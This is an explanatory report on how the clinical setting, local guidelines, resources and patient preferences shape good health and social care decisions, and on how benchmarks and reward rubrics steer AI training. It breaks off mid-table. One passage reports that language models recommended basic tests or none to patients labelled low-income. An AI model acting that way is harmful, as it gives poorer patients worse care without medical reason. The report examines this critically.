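# Fitting AI to Health and Care Settings: Evaluation Targets and Training Incentives

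## How health AI is trained, graded and used

Health care AI includes software that estimates a patient's risk, drafts a clinician's notes, reads scans or answers questions about symptoms. Its output can be medically sound but still wrong to act on, because the right decision depends on who the patient is, who is treating them and what care is available there. Developers try to account for these differences when they choose data, design tests and train models. The same problem arises in social care, which is non-medical support with daily living, at home or in a care home.

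In 2024, staff at Penda Health, a private company with 16 outpatient clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County, could press a button in the electronic record to send a visit's notes to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Many of the staff are clinical officers, who hold a degree but are not doctors. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. One clinician found the suggestions accurate but said that they sometimes named drugs not available in Kenya, or tests that a clinic of that level does not do. Such advice might have been fine in a well-equipped hospital, but a clinical officer at Penda could not use it.

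Such cases were rare at Penda. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* also found only seven among nearly 1,500 responses from a tool in African primary care. But they show the problem in its simplest form. The setting of an output is the place, patients, staff, resources, rules and purpose for which a system produces it. A contextual error is an output that is plausible in general but wrong or useless for the particular patient or setting. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) gives the example of advice to "consult a cardiologist immediately" in a region with no specialists.

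Contextual errors differ from the better-known problem of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. *AI Health Faculty Affiliate Monica Agrawal’s Work on Chatbot Safety* (Spivey, 2026) describes answers that are "technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context". Fact-checking will not catch these, since every statement in the answer may be true. The missing context is often the patient's health. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) points out that advice to fast, lift heavy weights or try a home remedy is mostly harmless to people in good health, but can be dangerous for someone who has an ulcer, has had surgery or lives with an eating disorder.

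### Where contextual errors come from

The fullest explanation of why medical AI can fail in practice comes from *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026). First, a model trained on data from one hospital, region or population often does worse elsewhere because the patients and records differ, a problem known as distribution shift. Second, many models learn from general medical literature, exam-style questions or narrow tasks, which contain little of the messiness of actual care.

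They then describe three places where context is lost, illustrating each with an invented patient or study. The first is medical specialty. A patient with a rare disease has neurological and lung symptoms and sees a neurologist and a pulmonologist. Each thinks mainly of disorders of their own organ, and neither considers a single disease that would explain all the symptoms. A model trained on data divided by specialty can have the same narrow focus.

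An international team builds a score for organ function, and patients with similar health profiles get different scores because nobody adjusted the model for regional differences in disease rates or care delivery. Li and colleagues want scores to differ when there is a reason, such as local disease rates or poor access to follow-up care, but object to differences caused by an uncalibrated model or demographic bias in the data.

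In the last case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms, having never acted on a referral to oncology. A reminder to book the appointment, the obvious response, won't help if the patient lives far from the clinic, lacks transport or childcare, or can't take time off work. The paper instead suggests a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. It is debatable how much this would help, since it wouldn't make the oncologist any easier to reach.

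The cases are invented, so they illustrate how contextual errors arise but not how often. Li and colleagues also propose a general solution, "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to each new context without retraining.

### Predictive models, language models and their users

Health AI has two main types. A predictive model takes inputs such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values and outputs a risk, such as the probability that a patient on a ward will deteriorate overnight. Staff usually see this risk as an alert or a ranked list. A language model takes text and outputs text, such as a draft note, a summary of research or a reply to a question.

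Predictive models and language models go wrong in different ways. A predictive model produces one number, which may be wrong, and the setting affects both the records the model learned from and what staff do when the number is high. A language model's answer may contain a drug, a dose, a test and a referral, any of which may be unsuitable for the setting. But a user can describe the setting to a language model in ordinary words, which is impossible with a model that accepts only a fixed list of measurements.

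Hospitals are the main users of predictive models. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to have it. Hospitals most often used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, but its use for billing and scheduling was growing fastest. Hospitals added language models to their records later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* cites a survey of 2,174 hospitals, in which 31.5% had generative AI in their records system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

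Individual clinicians have adopted AI faster. The American Medical Association's (AMA) *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, mostly to summarise research and write up care. The exact figure is uncertain because reports of what appears to be the same annual survey differ. The ASCO Post's *AMA survey finds rapid growth in physician AI adoption* gives the sample as 1,692 physicians, while TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 2,051 physicians and a share of 72%. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) quotes figures showing that 46% of US nurses and 26% of allied health workers, such as physical therapists and paramedics, use AI weekly.

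Patients use language models directly, without a clinician. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, such as working out their own diagnosis or learning more about lab results. An OpenAI survey found that three in five used AI tools for health within three months, but "AI tools" is a wider category than chatbots, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. The company also says more than 40 million people a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, health questions. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), which covers a new product for personal health data, gives the weekly figure as over 230 million.

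These users often ask for help from home at night. OpenAI says that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Advice to "see a specialist today" is hard to follow at night or far from a hospital. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) also notes that no professional is overseeing the exchange when the patient decides what to do.

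There are far fewer figures for care workers. *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports that 43% of providers in England use monitoring equipment with sensors and 27% have no care technology. The survey covers care technology in general, so it doesn't measure how many of those sensors feed a predictive model.

### Where a developer can act

Before training, a developer chooses whose records the system will learn from and what will count as a right answer (the target). The result people want, such as a life without seizures, may be missing from the records or take years to appear, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), the proxy for good treatment is agreement with the drugs that the treating doctor chose. Those choices reflect clinical judgment, but also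 price, availability and the formulary (the list of drugs that a health service supplies). A system that copies local doctors will tend not to recommend drugs that nobody can buy, but it may keep leaving them out after the supply improves, until someone retrains it.

The model then learns from examples. For a predictive model, these are past patients whose results are on record, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions come close to those results. A language model first learns general patterns from a vast collection of text (pretraining), then learns from a smaller set of worked examples for a particular job (fine-tuning), such as patients' questions with answers that clinicians wrote. Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs curated examples, which are often scarce for rare conditions and for certain groups of patients.

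In training by reward, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer. For a model that lists possible diagnoses, Li and colleagues sketch a reward that falls when a disease does not match the symptoms and rises when the list moves sensibly from common diseases to rare ones and fits the patient's circumstances.

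Most health questions have no answer key, so the reward has to come from judgments of quality. These judgments can be made with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring one answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical language models, includes a criterion for whether the system asks about signs such as shortness of breath or bluish lips when the user has said too little to show whether there is an emergency.

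Graders, the people or models that decide whether an answer meets each criterion, also need to know the setting. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of care at Penda, human graders received instructions explaining that they were judging clinical officers in busy, low-resource clinics. The instructions sorted tests into those the clinic could do cheaply and quickly, those that were expensive or slow, and those that required a referral. They also explained that these clinics refer patients elsewhere to start HIV or tuberculosis treatment. Without that information, a conscientious grader in another country could easily mark a correct referral as a missed treatment.

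Testing uses the same tools on a system that is ready, or nearly ready, for use. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems. *ClinConsensus* is a benchmark, and a medical exam with an answer key can be one too. Penda tested its tool more informally. Before clinicians got access, its technology team ran representative cases through the tool in a sandbox, away from live care, and tried to provoke bad answers.

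Penda relied almost entirely on the prompt, the instructions that a model receives at the time of use. It did no fine-tuning, and the tool did not look up documents before answering. Obong'o and colleagues say that the most important safeguards in the prompt were those that localised the context. The model also received the patient's age, sex, vital signs, clinical notes, test results, diagnosis and medication orders. These describe the patient but not local conditions, such as which drugs the pharmacy has in stock, so the prompt had to supply that context.

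Monitoring starts once people depend on the system. Penda's clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. A thumbs up is also a proxy, and apparently a crude one, since the complaint about unavailable drugs came out only in interviews. Most US hospitals told ASTP that they evaluate predictive models for accuracy and bias and check them after installation, but fewer do so for all or most of their models.

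### Why a test is also an incentive

Developers work on what they can measure. A team choosing between two versions of a model usually keeps the one that scores higher and quotes the score to buyers. If the test's rubric is also used to compute the reward during training, training raises the score directly. Whatever the test measures then becomes the evaluation target, which is what developers try to improve, even if nobody chose it with a rural clinic or a care home in mind.

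The usual tests of medical AI are therefore a concern. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Exam questions generally come with the relevant facts already selected, so a model can do well on them without having to find out where the patient is or what the clinic has. They also look nothing like the questions patients type, according to Spivey, who describes a collection of 11,000 real health conversations gathered by Agrawal's team at Duke University. Handler warns that commercial pressure may make the problem worse by leading vendors of patient-facing tools to favour simulations, engagement figures and short-term measures over what happens to patients.

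A test can also assume a setting that its users did not choose. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, the chatbot lost marks because its Indian dietary advice did not match a list of fish on the US market and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law. Training the chatbot to raise that score would have made it worse for the women who used it.

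A rubric written for the right country can still overlook a patient's own circumstances. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that scoring single responses against a fixed rubric will miss many dangers, because people often mention a condition such as an ulcer or an eating disorder several turns earlier or in another conversation. A developer gains nothing on such a test by making the system use that earlier information.

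The incentive can also work in a clinic's favour. One criterion in *ClinConsensus* is whether a system reasonably covers the common diseases of resource-poor regions as well as those of high-income areas. A developer who neglects the diseases of poorer regions therefore loses points.

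## Why the right decision differs between settings

Two patients can have the same symptoms and the same test result, and a good doctor may still treat one and send the other home. The disease may be common where one lives and rare where the other lives. A drug may do one of them more harm, or a conclusive test may be a day's journey away. The person deciding may be a specialist or a school nurse, the law and the national guidelines may differ, and the two patients may want different things.

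### How common the disease is

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it comes back positive in 90% of people who have the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning it comes back negative in 95% of people who don't. A city clinic and a rural clinic each use it on 10,000 patients. At the city clinic 20% of patients have the disease, and at the rural clinic 1% do.

| | City clinic | Rural clinic |
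|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Of these, positive results | 1,800 | 90 |
| Patients without the disease | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, positive results | 400 | 495 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 1,800 of 2,200 (82%) | 90 of 585 (15%) |

The test works equally well in both places. But so many of the rural clinic's patients are healthy that the 5% of them who get false alarms far outnumber the sick patients the test detects. A doctor or a language model that takes "positive" to mean "probably ill" will usually be right in the city but wrong more than five times out of six at the rural clinic.

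The patient's own signs also change the probability. For sore throats, doctors use the Centor score, which counts signs of infection with group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. Patient.info's *Sore throat* puts the chance of strep at 32–56% for patients with three or four signs and at 3–17% for those with two or fewer.

### When treating does more good than harm

Whether to treat depends on the probability of disease and on the harms of treating or not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is toxic, so they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving it to someone with a suspicious lung lesion. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm.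 *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, credits two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, with bringing the idea into medicine in 1975.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a value: U1 if the patient is ill and gets treatment, U2 if the patient is well and gets treatment, U3 if the patient is ill and goes without, and U4 if the patient is well and goes without. If p is the probability of disease, the expected value of each choice (its average over many such patients) is:

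- treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The benefit of treatment is what an ill patient gains from it, U1 − U3. The harm is what a patient without the disease loses by it, U4 − U2. Subtracting the value of not treating from the value of treating leaves p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm. This is above zero, and treatment is worthwhile, when p is greater than

harm / (harm + benefit)

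Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so the unit can be anything that applies to both, such as days of healthy life.

If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The city patient with a positive test should get the treatment because the chance of illness is 82%, while the rural patient's chance of 15% is too low to justify it. At a 20% threshold, it is worth treating up to four healthy people for every ill one. Net benefit, a score for predictive models, uses the same ratio.

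Now suppose the rural clinic's patients live too far away to come back if they go home untreated and get worse. Advising them to return wouldn't help, so treating them at once is worth more. If the benefit rises to 9, the threshold falls to 1/10, or 10%, and both patients should get the treatment, even though the disease, test and drug are the same as before.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended the method to the choice of whether to test at all. A test is useful only if its result could change the decision, which is true only within a certain range of disease probabilities. Below that range the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above it the doctor should treat without testing. In the example, if the test is free and harmless and the treatment threshold is 20%, the range runs from about 1.4% to 70%. Testing is not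 useful at the rural clinic, where 1% of patients have the disease, because even a positive result would not lead to treatment. If the treatment threshold falls to 10%, the range becomes about 0.6% to 51%, and testing becomes useful at the rural clinic because a positive result would now lead to treatment.

The formula fits a disease that a patient either has or doesn't have. Many treatments instead aim to prevent an event, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if the clot is both the disease and the bad outcome, the formula counts it twice. They instead treat the patient's tendency to clot as certain and calculate how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. That threshold is the risk of harm from the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and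 prevented 80% of clots, and a bleed was as bad as a clot, it would be worth taking at any clot risk above 2.5%. They say nearly everyone should take such drugs for three to six months after a first clot. After that, the risk of another clot drops, and the decision depends on how that risk compares with the patient's risk of bleeding.

Doctors haven't used the threshold model much. Djulbegovic and colleagues admit that its calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly far from those doctors act on. People don't reliably maximise expected value, and putting numbers on the harm and the benefit is often the hardest part. Still, the formula shows which facts about a setting can change a decision, and in which direction.

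### What the patient wants

People put different values on the same harm. In *Evidence based medicine*, a founding text of the movement to base treatment on research, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) defined the practice as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. They counted the compassionate use of patients' "predicaments, rights, and preferences" as part of a doctor's expertise, and wanted doctors to check that a guideline matches the patient's condition, predicament and preferences before applying it. On this view, a doctor is practising good medicine when they depart from the usual treatment because an informed patient doesn't want it.

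Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. Suppose a patient at the rural clinic minds the side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed, and ill and healthy people suffer the same side effects. The harm then rises from 1 to 2, and the benefit, which is what remains after side effects, falls from 9 to 8. The threshold doubles to 20%. With a 15% chance of being ill, this patient can reasonably refuse a drug that a neighbour with the same result should take.

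Research on what patients value gives averages, which help people writing guidelines but can't replace asking each patient. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) cites a review in which avoiding a stroke mattered about three times as much to typical patients as avoiding major bleeding in the gut. Views varied moderately between patients, so some will choose differently from the average. Preferences matter at least as much in social care, where the aim is often to let someone live as they wish.

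### Available care, professional roles and the law

The best treatment may not be available locally. For some cervical cancers, the usual operation is a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and tissue around it. *Barriers and Challenges to Treatment Alternatives for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* notes that this surgery, like chemotherapy and radiotherapy, is unavailable in many parts of the world. The surgery also requires special training and carries a higher risk of bleeding, infection and injury than a simple hysterectomy. The paper suggests that the simpler operation, sometimes after chemotherapy, may be more realistic where resources are limited.

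The right decision also depends on who is making it. The Burkina Faso study uses the broader term "decision threshold" because a clinician may be deciding whether to refer someone to a higher level of care. A clinical officer can be right to refer a patient at a probability of disease far too low for a specialist to start a toxic drug.

Health New Zealand's *Aotearoa New Zealand Guidelines for the Prevention, Diagnosis, and Management* (2024) show how the right decision can depend on staff roles and local law. They cover acute rheumatic fever, an immune reaction to strep infection that can permanently damage the heart. When a high-risk patient has a sore throat, a clinic can start antibiotics straight away and stop them if the swab is negative. Staff in school programmes normally take a swab and wait for the result, unless it is likely to be late or they can't follow the child up. Rheumatic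 fever is also notifiable in New Zealand, so clinicians have to report suspected cases to the public health service. Advice that omits this step is incomplete there, though it may be complete in another country.

### How guideline panels build context in

Most clinicians lack the time to work through the evidence for each decision, so they rely on guidelines. GRADE, a working group founded in 2000, develops methods for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. A panel using its Evidence-to-Decision framework must first state which patients, treatments, outcomes and setting the question concerns, and whose perspective it is taking. For a decision about a whole population, the panel then works through 12 criteria. These cover how serious the problem is, how large and certain the good and bad effects are, how people value them and whether the good outweighs the bad. They also cover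 costs, cost-effectiveness, fairness, acceptability and feasibility.

Alonso-Coello and colleagues demonstrate the framework with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin, an old and cheap drug, prevents many of these strokes but requires frequent blood tests that dabigatran doesn't need. In the main trial, about 34 in every 1,000 patients on warfarin had a stroke or similar clot over two years, and dabigatran prevented about 11 of those. For 66,000 patients, dabigatran would cost an estimated €30 million a year more than warfarin. In the scenario, a panel working for a national health system suggests switching only patients whose blood test results stay poor even though they take their warfarin properly.

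A panel advising individual patients with good insurance might recommend the new drugs more widely, because they are easier to take. The health system's panel also thought dabigatran might help people who can't easily get blood tests, though it had no direct evidence for this. The same trial results can therefore lead to different recommendations, depending on who pays and how far away the laboratory is.

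GRADE panels also label recommendations as strong or conditional. According to a table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so the clinician should take time to find out what the patient wants. A test that accepts only the majority choice as correct treats a conditional recommendation as a strong one.

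Panels can also reuse evidence from another country and make their own judgments. The *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline* did this for rheumatoid arthritis in the Eastern Mediterranean. The American reviewers shared their data files, and the regional team wrote its own frameworks covering values, cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility, which the American guideline lacked.

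There is some evidence that such frameworks improve guidelines. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* (Meneses‐Echavez, Alonso‐Coello and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 66 guidelines from 17 countries. Those that used a framework scored higher on two standard measures of guideline quality. But careful panels may be more likely to use a framework, and all the reviewers belong to the GRADE group. They want more research on guidelines from Asia, Latin America and Africa.

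Resource-stratified guidelines give separate recommendations for different levels of resources. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) uses four tiers, adapted from a framework for breast cancer care. *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer* (Shastri, Temin and colleagues, 2022) applies these tiers to screening for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer.

| Resources | Ages | How often to test for HPV |
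|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 25–65 | Every 5 years |
| Enhanced | 30–65 | Every 5 years, then every 10 after two negative tests |
| Limited | 30–49 | Every 10 years |
| Basic | 30–49 | One to three times in a lifetime |

The next step after an abnormal follow-up test also depends on the setting. In a well-equipped setting, the woman gets a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix. In a limited setting, she gets one if it is available and otherwise goes straight to treatment. In a basic setting, she goes straight to treatment. Women who have just given birth should be screened after six weeks in basic settings and after six months elsewhere, perhaps because a woman in a basic setting may not come back.

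The tiers don't correspond neatly to countries. ASCO's guideline *Early Detection for Colorectal Cancer* emphasises that resources also vary within a country, for example between towns and rural areas. An AI system therefore can't determine which tier applies just from being told that a patient is in India.

### Guidelines that disagree

Sore throats are a clear example of two countries giving different advice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, wants to limit antibiotics because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. It advises that most people recover within a week without antibiotics, whether the cause is viral or bacterial, and that withholding them rarely leads to complications. Doctors use the Centor or FeverPAIN score to identify the patients who are more likely to benefit from them.

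In New Zealand, the main reason to treat strep throat is to prevent rheumatic fever. Pharmacy Today's *Reduce the risk of sore throat progressing to rheumatic fever* notes that most other developed countries have virtually eliminated the disease. In New Zealand, first attacks still occur at rates of 32.9 per 100,000 among Pacific peoples and 13.8 per 100,000 among Māori. Health New Zealand therefore recommends ten days of antibiotics for strep throat in people at higher risk, meaning Māori and Pacific people aged 3 to 35 and anyone with a personal or family history of the disease. If staff can't be sure of following a patient up, they should give the full course without waiting for a swab. As in the worked example, the threshold for treatment is lower when the patient may not return.

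Pharmacy Today says that strep throat leads to rheumatic fever in 0.3% to 3% of people, and Health New Zealand says that antibiotics cut that risk by up to two-thirds. At best, then, doctors prevent roughly one case for every 50 to 500 strep throats they treat. Treatment may be well worth it because rheumatic fever can damage a child's heart for life, although the two-thirds figure comes from studies done before the 1960s.

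New Zealanders with a sore throat who are at low risk of rheumatic fever usually get neither a swab nor antibiotics, which is close to the English advice. So a chatbot answering a parent in Auckland needs to know the family's risk as well as the country. Ethnicity is only a rough guide to that risk. Health New Zealand says the danger is greatest for Māori and Pacific children living in poorer conditions, and a rule based on its figures may not hold for a Pacific family in London.

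Cervical screening differs between settings mainly because of resources. *Cervical Cancer Screening Recommendations* lists advice from several bodies. The European Commission recommends that European Union countries offer HPV tests at least five years apart from age 30 to 65. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose advice also has to work in countries with few laboratories, recommends a test every five to ten years from 30 to 50. Where HPV tests are unavailable, it accepts a smear test or visual inspection of the cervix with dilute acetic acid every three years. It advises women with HIV to start at 25 and have tests more often. The European advice also includes offering home sampling kits to women who decline an examination and reconsidering the schedule for those who have had the HPV vaccine.

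AusDoc's *New guidance supports antibiotics for unconfirmed strep A* reports that new Australian guidelines recommend antibiotics for high-risk children with sore throats even if no test has confirmed strep. The WHO's 2024 guideline recommends them only after confirmation. Slow test results in remote communities could justify the Australian position, but the two panels may also have judged the same evidence differently.

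### When "context" becomes an excuse

The strongest objection to fitting decisions to settings is that it can make worse care for poor people look correct. Under ASCO's tiers, a woman in a maximal setting could have nine HPV tests between 25 and 65, while a woman in a basic setting gets one to three, though nothing about her body means she needs fewer. If an AI system learns that one test is the right answer for her, and a benchmark rewards it for saying so, a limit caused by a shortage starts to look like medical advice.

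Language models may already recommend less testing for lower-income patients, even without a shortage to justify it. Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues cite an evaluation in which nine models received identical clinical details with different patient labels. The models tended to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled high-income, and often basic tests or none for those labelled low- or middle-income.

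Local practice can be a poor guide too. Sackett and colleagues noted "striking variations" in how often clinicians provide the same interventions, and some of those clinicians were probably making the wrong choice for their patients. A system trained to copy local prescriptions, like the one for epilepsy, would also copy clinicians' bad habits.

Whether a difference in care is justified depends on the reason for it. Variation is justified if it follows from a fact that changes the decision, such as a higher risk of rheumatic fever, a long journey to the clinic or a patient's dislike of side effects. It is unwarranted if the relevant facts are the same and care differs because of habit, prejudice or a guess about what someone can afford. Differences based on income labels are unwarranted because a low income doesn't alter which scan would find the disease. It may affect whether the patient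 can pay, but the doctor should still recommend the scan and discuss the cost.

Preferences need the same scrutiny. A patient who turns down a referral because of the bus fare may still want the appointment, and recording the refusal as a preference would hide a problem that someone could solve.

Shortages are more difficult because a missing test changes what a clinician can do today. Shastri and colleagues tell clinicians to follow the highest tier that their resources allow. Basic settings may use visual inspection for now but should move to HPV testing as soon as they can, and places with no screening programme should build one. Alonso-Coello and colleagues similarly allow a panel to make a strong recommendation to policymakers even when clinicians can't yet follow it. An AI can likewise give the best available option and name the better one that is missing, so that the shortage stays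 visible and the clinician knows what to change when the supplies arrive.

This reply doesn't fully deal with money. In a Norwegian study that Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite, dabigatran was probably good value if the health system would pay €70,000 for an extra year of healthy life, but not if it would pay less than €38,000. A poorer country could therefore turn the drug down for patients who would benefit just as much. Sackett and colleagues said that managers who use evidence-based medicine to cut costs are misusing it. But a health system with a fixed budget has to choose, because money spent on dabigatran can't be spent on anything else. If it refuses the drug, it should at least present this as a budget decision, which citizens can dispute, and not as a finding that its patients don't need the drug.

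Some duties should hold in every setting, and the most important is recognising an emergency. Health New Zealand tells clinicians to check whether a patient is acutely unwell before considering rheumatic fever risk, and staff should send a patient with signs of sepsis or an abscess near the tonsils to hospital whatever their risk group. Missing sepsis is still a mistake when the hospital is six hours away, though the clinician may have to do more before the journey.

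Other duties are more routine. A clinician should check for a penicillin allergy before prescribing penicillin, even in a clinic with few resources. ASCO recommends a follow-up HPV test 12 months after treatment in all four tiers. Patients also need to understand the advice they get. NICE recommends telling everyone with a sore throat how long it usually lasts and how to manage the pain and fever. Health New Zealand asks staff treating repeated strep infections to check what the family has understood and help them finish the treatment.

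## What a good output means in social care

People can disagree about the aim of social care itself. In medicine, by contrast, doctors in London and Auckland may treat a sore throat differently, but they both want the patient to recover without complications. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a white paper from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the purpose of care as helping people who are disabled, ill or otherwise in need of support to live as independently as they can, with dignity and control over their lives. Care includes washing, meals, company and emotional support, and unpaid family and friends provide much of it.

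A clinical target captures little of what matters in social care. A home care worker can dress a man in five minutes, or spend twenty minutes helping him dress himself. His blood pressure will be the same either way, but if he dresses himself he keeps a skill he needs to go on living at home. A disabled woman of 30 who employs her own assistants may want help getting to work or to a concert, and may have no illness to treat. Care home residents often have serious illnesses, but they also live there, so decisions about mealtimes and locked doors affect their whole day.

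In social care, the person's wishes largely determine the aim. In medicine, a patient's preferences can change which treatment is best, but the aim is still usually better health. Two people with the same social care needs may want different lives, so there is often no single correct answer. A person may also want to accept a risk that a clinician would remove.

### One resident, two rubrics

Suppose an 84-year-old woman in a care home has fallen twice this year. She likes to walk to the garden alone before breakfast. A care worker asks a language model to draft the falls section of her care plan. Here are two invented rubrics for grading the draft, with one point per criterion.

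| Clinical rubric: prevent falls and injuries | Care rubric: help her live as she wishes |
|---|---|
| Checks for treatable causes, such as a drug that makes her dizzy | Records why the walk matters to her, in her own words |
| Refers her for strength and balance exercises | Has staff find out whether she understands the risk and can weigh it up |
| Recommends a walking aid and suitable shoes | Offers ways to make the walk safer and lets her choose among them |
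| Has a member of staff go with her on every walk | Adds no supervision or alarm that she hasn't agreed to |
| Tells staff what to do if she falls | Tells staff what to do if she falls |

One draft includes a medication review, exercises, a walking frame, good shoes, staff to go with her on every walk, a chair alarm and instructions for what to do after a fall. It scores five out of five on the clinical rubric and one on the care rubric. Another draft keeps everything except the escort and the alarm. Instead, staff ask her about the walk and the risk of a broken hip, offer her a call button or a later start, when more staff are around, and leave the choice to her. It scores four on the clinical rubric and five on the care rubric.

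The rubrics conflict only on whether someone must go with her. But a developer who kept whichever model scored higher on the clinical rubric would choose the one that stops her from walking alone. A draft could also get full marks on the care rubric without anyone noticing that a new sleeping pill makes her dizzy. A rubric for care homes should combine the two and drop the rule about constant supervision.

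The care rubric doesn't require her to walk alone, either. A neighbour with the same history of falls might be frightened and want company, and a plan for a member of staff to walk beside her could then get full marks. The criteria allow for different answers because they check whether the plan fits the person, which the grader can judge only by knowing what that person wants.

Dementia makes the case harder. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults who can understand and weigh up a decision make it for themselves, even if others think it unwise. If she can't do that, staff must decide in her best interests, taking her wishes into account and considering less restrictive options. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing from the Social Care Institute for Excellence, reports that councils are still unsure whether AI tools should play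 any part in these decisions. A motion sensor that alerted staff if she didn't return might let her keep walking alone for longer, but it would also track her movements in her own home.

### How the Oxford project defined responsible use

The main attempt to say what people in social care want from AI began at Oxford in February 2024. Thirty organisations and individuals called for a shared framework for generative AI, which produces text or images, in a joint statement (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024). The institute ran the project with a consultancy and the Digital Care Hub, which supports care providers with technology. The project grew to more than 70 participants, mainly from England. They included people who draw on care (the sector's term for those who receive it), family carers, care workers, providers, technology suppliers, academics and policymakers.

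Working groups for people with similar roles wrote their own documents, and another group examined all the results. The whole collaboration then met to settle a definition, under which AI use is responsible if it "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". The definition lists independence, dignity, equality, wellbeing, human rights, and choice and control among those values.

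The participants agreed what care is for before asking how AI could help or harm it. If they had started from the shortage of staff, any tool that saved time would have looked like a success. Under their definition, the time saved has to do some good for the person receiving care. But the definition doesn't rank the values. With the walk to the garden, the woman's independence conflicts with one view of her wellbeing. Because the definition includes the word "unfairly", someone also has to judge which breaches are fair.

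Care workers made more specific demands. Frontline staff from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford in May 2024 and wrote The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*. They thought AI could help with their work but couldn't replace them. They asked developers to align products with the values of care, involve care workers meaningfully and pay them for it, and be open about a product's limits and its use of data instead of giving a "sales pitch". They asked employers for training, work devices and clear policies, and expected employers to take full responsibility for any harm when staff had followed the procedures. Without that protection, a care worker who approved a faulty draft could take the blame for a product that somebody else bought.

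Caroline Green, who led the project at the institute, recalls that the suppliers wanted to show they were responsible but first had to work out what the definition meant in practice. They wrote a pledge, and Thorn and Casson's *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care* lists its headings, which include ethical innovation, responsible use of data, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI* reports that several suppliers had signed by its launch in March 2025. The headings are broad enough that a supplier and a care home could both endorse them and still disagree about a particular product.

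The project has since moved towards firmer requirements. Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, describes a new AI Alliance in Care, which is writing recommendations for companies and care providers. Green also describes the Caregiving AI Responsibility Initiative, a joint venture with the American organisation FamTech.org that aims to produce minimum standards companies would be accountable for meeting. The Institute for Ethics in AI reported in 2026 that official government guidance for social care includes the project's outputs.

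### What a test could check

Some of the project's criteria could be tested in the system's output, while others need an audit or a conversation with the person.

| Request | Possible check |
|---|---|
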